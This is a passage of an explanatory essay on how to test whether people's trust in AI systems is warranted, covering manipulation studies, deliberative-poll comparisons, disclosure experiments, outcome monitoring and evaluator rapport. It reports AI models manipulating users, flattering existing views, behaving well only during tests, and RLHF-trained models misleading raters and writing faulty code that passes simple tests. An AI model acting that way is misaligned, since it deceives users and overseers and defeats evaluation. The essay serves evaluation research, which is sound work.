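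Measuring the model's tactics and measuring their effect on people gave different results. When instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed what people believed or did about policy. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other people or sowed doubt about the world around them. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

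The instructions did make some difference on investments, where the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs, and on health, where it got more people to switch sides. Overall, the model had the most influence on investments and the least on health. Results from India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a system that passes a test on policy in the UK will pass one on health in India.

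In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and some versions of it had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The study also tested four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation, and none of their scores correlated with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models predicted the change directly with moderate success (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5), but some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it.

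Counting tactics is still worthwhile because it provides evidence about the system. A system that tries to frighten people into agreement is not trustworthy, even if they ignore it. But the count is poor evidence of how persuadable people are, and a regulator may need to measure both. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and researchers cannot ethically cause such harm to test for it.

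Neither measure shows whether the influence was deserved. The DeepMind researchers counted any move in the intended direction, including moves by people who had heard a good argument. Researchers could learn more by having the same system argue for each side with different people. If people move equally far toward whichever side it takes, their agreement does not depend on which side is right, though both sides may have had sound arguments.

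### Comparing opinion changes with deliberative polls

Another test compares the system's influence with a kind that most people consider fair. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The changes in their answers indicate what the public might think if it had time to consider the matter.

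In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with those in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations with AI. There was no such pattern in the control group.

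In the polls, deliberation had brought the average views of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Individual opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter people's existing views more than political opponents would, but they did not test this.

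This points to a weakness in the main comparison, which uses average opinions. Suppose a sycophantic system pushes supporters of a proposal further in favour and opponents further against. The average could stay the same, and the system would then pass the test on any proposal where the poll had changed little. Evaluators therefore need to look at the spread of opinions as well as the average.

The six models had about the same influence, even though participants rated them very differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities. If enjoyment strongly increased influence, the more enjoyable models should have changed more minds. But the models also differed in other ways, and the conversations lasted only about ten minutes.

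Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard. The organisers choose the experts and briefing materials, and a model might change someone's mind for the better by mentioning a fact the poll left out. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend examining large differences one at a time, especially those that would benefit the model's maker. Six of their twelve topics were about how chatbots should behave, in which the makers have an obvious interest. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All the data are from the United States.

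### Asking again after full disclosure

Researchers can turn Baier's suggestion that proper trust survives when both parties are fully aware of it into a test. They measure a belief before and after a conversation, reveal what they had instructed the system to do, and measure the belief again. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) uses this design, with belief rated from 0 to 100. If the belief falls after the disclosure, it probably depended partly on the person not knowing something about the system.

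In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and half of them had an interface that pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics. People with the interface rated the agent's good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 among those without it. Both groups thought less of the advice after learning the agent's true incentive. On three of the five items, ratings fell more among people who had seen no warnings, as one would expect if they had more to learn.

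Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups. This weakens the test, because a disclosure may simply make people suspicious. To check this, researchers could make an equally detailed disclosure about an honest system. If trust in that system falls just as far, the disclosure is not helping people tell the two systems apart.

A belief or choice that people keep after disclosure may still be unwarranted. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of readers who kept their book fell by only a few percentage points after disclosure, even though the recommendations had nothing to do with quality. People may stand by a choice because they have already made it or because the stakes are low. Others may change their answer because they think the researchers expect them to.

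Telling people beforehand avoids some of these problems, because researchers can randomly assign who is told. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people. Some saw only a label saying that they were talking to an AI, and others also learned that it was meant to persuade them. The second group was persuaded 6.7 points less on a scale from 0 to 100. About a fifth of that group did not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards, and the estimated effect on those who took it in was 8.6 points.

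A similar warning did not clearly reduce persuasion when Costello and colleagues had AI models argue against conspiracy theories. Those models relied mainly on facts and evidence, which are no less true when the source is trying to persuade. If that explains the difference, disclosure does what the test requires, because it weakens influence that depends on the source but not influence that depends on good reasons. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so testing this explanation would require a single study that varies both the quality of the arguments and the disclosure.

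### Tracking symptoms instead of the relationship

Psychotherapists have a different safeguard against a relationship that feels better than it is. In routine outcome monitoring, clients regularly fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms, and the therapist sees the results. More advanced systems compare each client's scores with those of earlier clients and flag anyone doing much worse than expected.

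Therapists need help recognizing when treatment is failing. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians predicted that three of 550 patients would get worse, but 40 did. *Why do patients go off track?* cites evidence that statistical methods predict failure better than clinicians do. A therapist who gets on well with a patient may find it especially hard to believe that the treatment isn't working.

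The benefits of feedback are real but small. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Lambert and co-authors found that feedback from one widely used system, the Outcome Questionnaire, improved symptoms by 0.14 standard deviations overall and 0.33 among patients who were not on track. For a second system, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, the overall effect was 0.40, though de Jong and colleagues list two later analyses with effects of 0.27 and 0.13. In the largest meta-analysis, which covers 58 studies, the effect was 0.15 overall and 0.17 for patients who were not on track. An effect of 0.15 means the average patient with feedback does better than about 56% of patients without it.

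Older estimates were more optimistic. Lambert and Shimokawa concluded that monitoring could halve the number of patients who get worse, according to *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*. Many of the trials are also weak. Most used the same questionnaire to give feedback and judge the result, so patients who kept seeing their scores may have learned to report progress. In some trials, up to half the clinicians did not use the feedback in their decisions, which would make monitoring look less effective than it could be.

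Monitoring still covers the relationship, but only once a client goes off track. *Working Towards the Development and Implementation of Precision Mental Healthcare* describes a system that then reviews five possible problem areas, including the alliance between client and therapist. A poor alliance might explain why a client is not improving, but the alliance is not itself a measure of improvement.

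A company with a therapy chatbot could do the same by sending users a standard symptom questionnaire every two weeks and looking for people whose symptoms get worse while their alliance scores stay high. The woman with the blood pressure tablets could likewise take a weekly reading from a home monitor, which does not depend on how she feels about her assistant.

However, outcomes are slow to appear, and other causes affect them. Someone's depression may lift because of a new job, so the company would need a comparison group to know whether the chatbot had helped. A person can also recover while believing something false, as Frank's work on therapeutic myths suggests. There is also no symptom to track for political opinions.

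### When a system behaves well only during tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI system could pass a test in a similar way. It might have learned in training to behave well in conversations that look like evaluations, or its maker might give evaluators a more careful version than the public gets.

Counting manipulative tactics before release and the comparison with deliberative polls would both fail in that case, because they cover only the replies the system gives during the test. DeepMind's outcome measures are also vulnerable, since a system that held back during the study would seem less persuasive than it is.

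One advantage of planting errors is that researchers decide what the system says, so the results about how well people tell errors from correct answers don't depend on how the system would have behaved by itself. But these results don't show how often the system makes mistakes or misleads people in ordinary use. Disclosure works only if someone knows what to disclose, so it can't expose an aim that nobody has found.

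Outcome monitoring is the hardest test to game because it covers ordinary use over months. A system would have to behave well all that time to pass, unless it could influence the measurements. For example, a chatbot trained to improve users' symptom scores might learn to talk people into reporting that they feel better. Someone other than the chatbot's maker should therefore collect the scores outside the app, along with measures that users cannot easily distort, such as blood pressure or days off work.

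Long-term monitoring can also detect harm that builds slowly or affects only a few people. A test in the first week of Kirk and colleagues' trial would have missed the growing sadness. Averages could hide a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which harmed only a few users, so evaluators should check results separately for groups such as lonely or very frequent users.

Model updates may offer the most direct test of warranted trust, which should fall when a system gets worse. Companies update their models often, and when a company gives a new model to a random share of users first, it has an experiment in which the accuracy changes while the name, the memories and perhaps the tone stay the same. The company could measure both models' error rates on the kinds of questions its users ask, then check whether people act on the worse model's advice less often after a few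 weeks. If they follow it just as readily, their trust was not tracking its accuracy. Outside evaluators could run this test only if the company shared its records or a regulator required it to.

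## When the overseer has rapport with the system

The doctor of the woman with the blood pressure tablets might use the same AI assistant to draft letters. After a year he is fond of it, because it is quick and pleasant and writes good letters. He also knows it better than anyone else at his clinic, but mostly from drafting letters. If the clinic asked him whether patients could safely consult it about medicines, he would hope that the answer was yes.

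Developers, evaluators and regulators can also develop rapport with the system. They may run careful tests on other people, but they also talk to the system themselves, and their feelings about it can affect which tests they run and how they interpret the results.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

Training on human approval can make a model's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge the output, with a bonus for judging correctly. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

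The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed people's judgements. The figures are rises in percentage points, and the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Approval of all answers | Mistaken judgements | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
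| Passages, reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

In a pilot for the programming task, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of, and its code became harder to read.

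The raters never talked to the models and did not know which version had produced an answer, so rapport cannot explain their mistakes. The result still matters here because hiding a model's identity does not protect evaluators from a convincing wrong answer. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

Later work is consistent with this, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion training made models less accurate. But it has not settled how well human evaluators cope. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which an "aligned" and a "misaligned" model argued for different answers. A third model, not told which was which, consistently rated the misaligned one as more manipulative, for instance because it left out key facts. The researchers left experiments with people for later.

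### Style in preference rankings

Many developers also judge their models by public "arenas", where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined nearly 50,000 of these votes and found that winning answers were about 20% longer on average. It also reports that human voters, GPT-4 and other models that rate answers favour features such as emojis, bold text and an affirmative tone.

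A longer answer may be a better one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to adjust an arena's ranking of AI systems for the length and formatting of their answers. The adjustment changed the ranking but could not show whether style had misled voters or helped them recognise good answers. In the paper's own study, of a French government-backed arena, bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with votes. Bold text might make a weak answer look organised, or it might help readers find the point.

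People also prefer systems that seem to talk as they do. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), how much users liked a conversation correlated with how similar they found the system's style to their own, at 0.75 in one kind of dialogue and 0.67 in another. The same users rated both liking and similarity, so those who enjoyed a conversation may have overestimated the similarity. If similarity does increase liking, an evaluator whose assistant has adapted to them over months may like it more than other users would like the versions they get.

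Friendliness by itself may matter less. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in perceived helpfulness (6.16 against 5.98) or preference (3.79 against 3.94). That agrees with the flood-barrier experiment, in which a warm tone did not reliably make an assistant more persuasive.

None of these studies shows how months of pleasant use affect the judgement of professional evaluators, whose job is to decide whether a system is safe. Wen and colleagues hired freelancers and students, and arena voters are members of the public. Professionals may be harder to sway because they know what to look for, but they also spend far more hours with the system, and attachment can begin before release. Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) quotes OpenAI's observation that, during early testing, users'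 language suggested they might be forming connections with the model.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased language model, to check whether it produced discriminatory language or hate speech. After months of conversation, some of it about religion and LaMDA's rights, he came to believe that it was sentient. He told the *Washington Post* this in June 2022 and published an edited transcript. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. The company fired him that year. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions the episode.

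Lemoine started with a narrow task and ended up judging whether LaMDA was sentient, a question with no agreed test. He told the newspaper that he reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and then tried to find experiments to prove it. In the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Language models tend to accept such premises, so LaMDA's agreement was weak evidence. Someone without Lemoine's history with LaMDA might have suggested the opposite to see whether it agreed with that too.

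The case doesn't prove that rapport misled him. His religious beliefs may have made him more inclined to see a mind in the system, and other people at Google talked to LaMDA without reaching his conclusion. Being attached to a system also doesn't make a person's claims about it false. But his colleagues, and perhaps he himself, could not tell how much of his judgement came from LaMDA's behaviour and how much from the relationship.

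### How auditors limit familiarity

Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer. They check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but they spend their days with its managers. The profession's international code of ethics lists familiarity, self-interest and "self-review" (checking one's own work) as separate threats to independence. An employee who evaluates an AI system may face all three if they like the system, own shares in the company and helped train the model. Replacing them with a colleague who has never used the system removes only the familiarity threat.

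The usual remedy is rotation. Since 2002, American law has required the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. EU law generally makes listed companies change their whole audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

Studies disagree about whether rotating auditors helps. In Australia, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit partners were less likely to warn that a financially troubled company might fail if they had audited it for more than seven years. But Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared American companies and found that financial reports were worse in the first two or three years with a new audit firm, and no worse after nine years or more. Companies that keep their auditors may differ in other ways from those that don't, so neither study shows that the length of the relationship caused these differences.

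Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory rotation of audit partners in China. Auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a partner's last year before rotation and in the new partner's first year. The new partners may have noticed things their predecessors had stopped seeing. The departing partners may have been more careful because they knew someone else would soon review their work.

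The problems with new audit firms suggest that an AI developer should change the person who leads an evaluation while keeping the team and its records. The Chinese result suggests telling evaluators in advance that a successor will repeat part of their work.

### Supervisors outside the relationship

A psychotherapist has to stay in a relationship with the client for therapy to work, so the profession adds a supervisor who has no relationship with the client. In a 2006 trial, Bambling and co-authors randomly assigned 127 people with depression to therapists with or without supervision. Clients of supervised therapists improved more and were more likely to stay in treatment. They also rated their alliance with the therapist higher, so supervision need not damage rapport.

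Outside observers of therapy find more ruptures in the therapeutic relationship than clients or therapists report. An AI evaluation could also use an outside observer, with one person using the system for months and another reading the conversations. The reader might notice that the system has stopped contradicting its evaluator. The reader needs the complete logs, because an evaluator who has grown fond of a system may leave its lapses out of a summary.

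### What developers and lawmakers ask for

Anthropic has adopted an aim close to the causal definition of warranted trust. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope for a world where people's trust in AI is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". They compare this with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can reasonably do without checking every fact if they have good reason to expect accuracy. They consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

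These are aims, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them. Endorsement on reflection is also a weak check on a bond, because someone attached to a system will probably endorse relying on it. People at Anthropic led the work, but the listed authors include several Claude models, so the models had some part in writing the standard for their own behaviour, which would count as self-review in an audit.

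OpenAI measures something narrower, emotional reliance on the model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) treats reliance as concerning when a user shows signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. It tests models with simulated users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 96.3% of messages complied, down from 99.5% for the previous model, though the drop was not statistically significant. The October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes simulated mental health conversations of this kind.

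A high score means the model seldom encourages unhealthy dependence, but it doesn't show whether people trust the model more when it is right. The woman's assistant could pass every such test, encourage her to see her friends, and still give her bad advice about her tablets.

Human experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance:

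agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the clinicians judged half the responses undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Even perfect agreement would not rule out bias, because evaluators who all like a system may all be lenient in the same way.

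The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Many companion chatbots will probably fall outside these rules.

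Automation bias differs from rapport because people can rely too much on a machine they don't like. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that the legislative history does not explain why. They also argue that the causes of automation bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between the companies that build a system and those that use it. A badly designed interface and an overworked employee may both contribute to the same mistake.

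Awareness may be a weak remedy, since a warning and a "Sponsored" label barely reduced the chatbots' influence in the book-buying experiment. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

A second person helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4% of them. If both have used the system for years and trust it in the same situations, they may miss the same ones, and the figure could be as high as 20%. The second person should therefore know the system less well, or at least have different experience with it.

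### Rules for a fair evaluation

Evaluators should fix their criteria before anyone starts talking to the system, so that nobody can later dismiss a bad answer as out of character. The doctor's clinic, for example, could decide that the assistant fails if even one of its answers to 500 test questions suggests changing a prescribed dose without telling the patient to ask a doctor. If the assistant passed, the clinic could be about 95% confident that it would give such answers to fewer than 0.6% of similar questions (3 ÷ 500).

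People who have never talked to the system should score its answers without knowing which system or version wrote them. Blind raters can still fall for a persuasive mistake, so they also need the correct answers or enough time to work them out. They could also score a plainly worded version of each answer. If the originals averaged 82 out of 100 and the plain versions 74, the wording would account for 8 points. Some of those points might reflect real clarity, and rewriting can lose content, so someone should look at the answers whose scores changed most.

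To help fill the gap in the evidence, a developer could also measure how rapport affects its own evaluators. It could randomly choose half of them to use the system every day for a month, then have everyone score the same answers, some with planted errors. Comparing the shares of flawed and correct answers each group approved would show whether familiarity had made people worse at telling the two apart or only more lenient.

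Testing with simulated users avoids the problem of human rapport. In August 2026 the independent evaluator Transluce reported on more than 50,000 conversations between simulated people in mental health crises and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Automated scoring has its own bias, because models that rate answers also give certain formats higher scores.

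### What distance costs

Someone who has used a system for a year may know things that a stranger with a list of questions might never find out, such as that it forgets instructions in long conversations or gives in the third time a user insists. To make its simulated users more realistic, even Transluce drew on information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support.

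Suppose a system has 100 serious faults. Newcomers notice 60 and report them all. Long-term users notice 90 but excuse a third of them, so they also report 60. If the long-term users instead recorded everything odd, whether or not they thought it mattered, and newcomers judged each item by the agreed criteria, the evaluation could find as many as 90.

Familiarity with an AI system also goes out of date in a way that familiarity with a company usually doesn't. When a developer replaces the model but keeps its name and manner, an experienced evaluator is still fond of the system, but what they know about its faults may no longer apply. Each major update is therefore a good time to bring in new evaluators.

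The doctor's experience would still be useful to his clinic. He could list everything that has gone wrong with his letters, and a pharmacist who has never used the assistant could turn the list into questions about medicines and score the answers.
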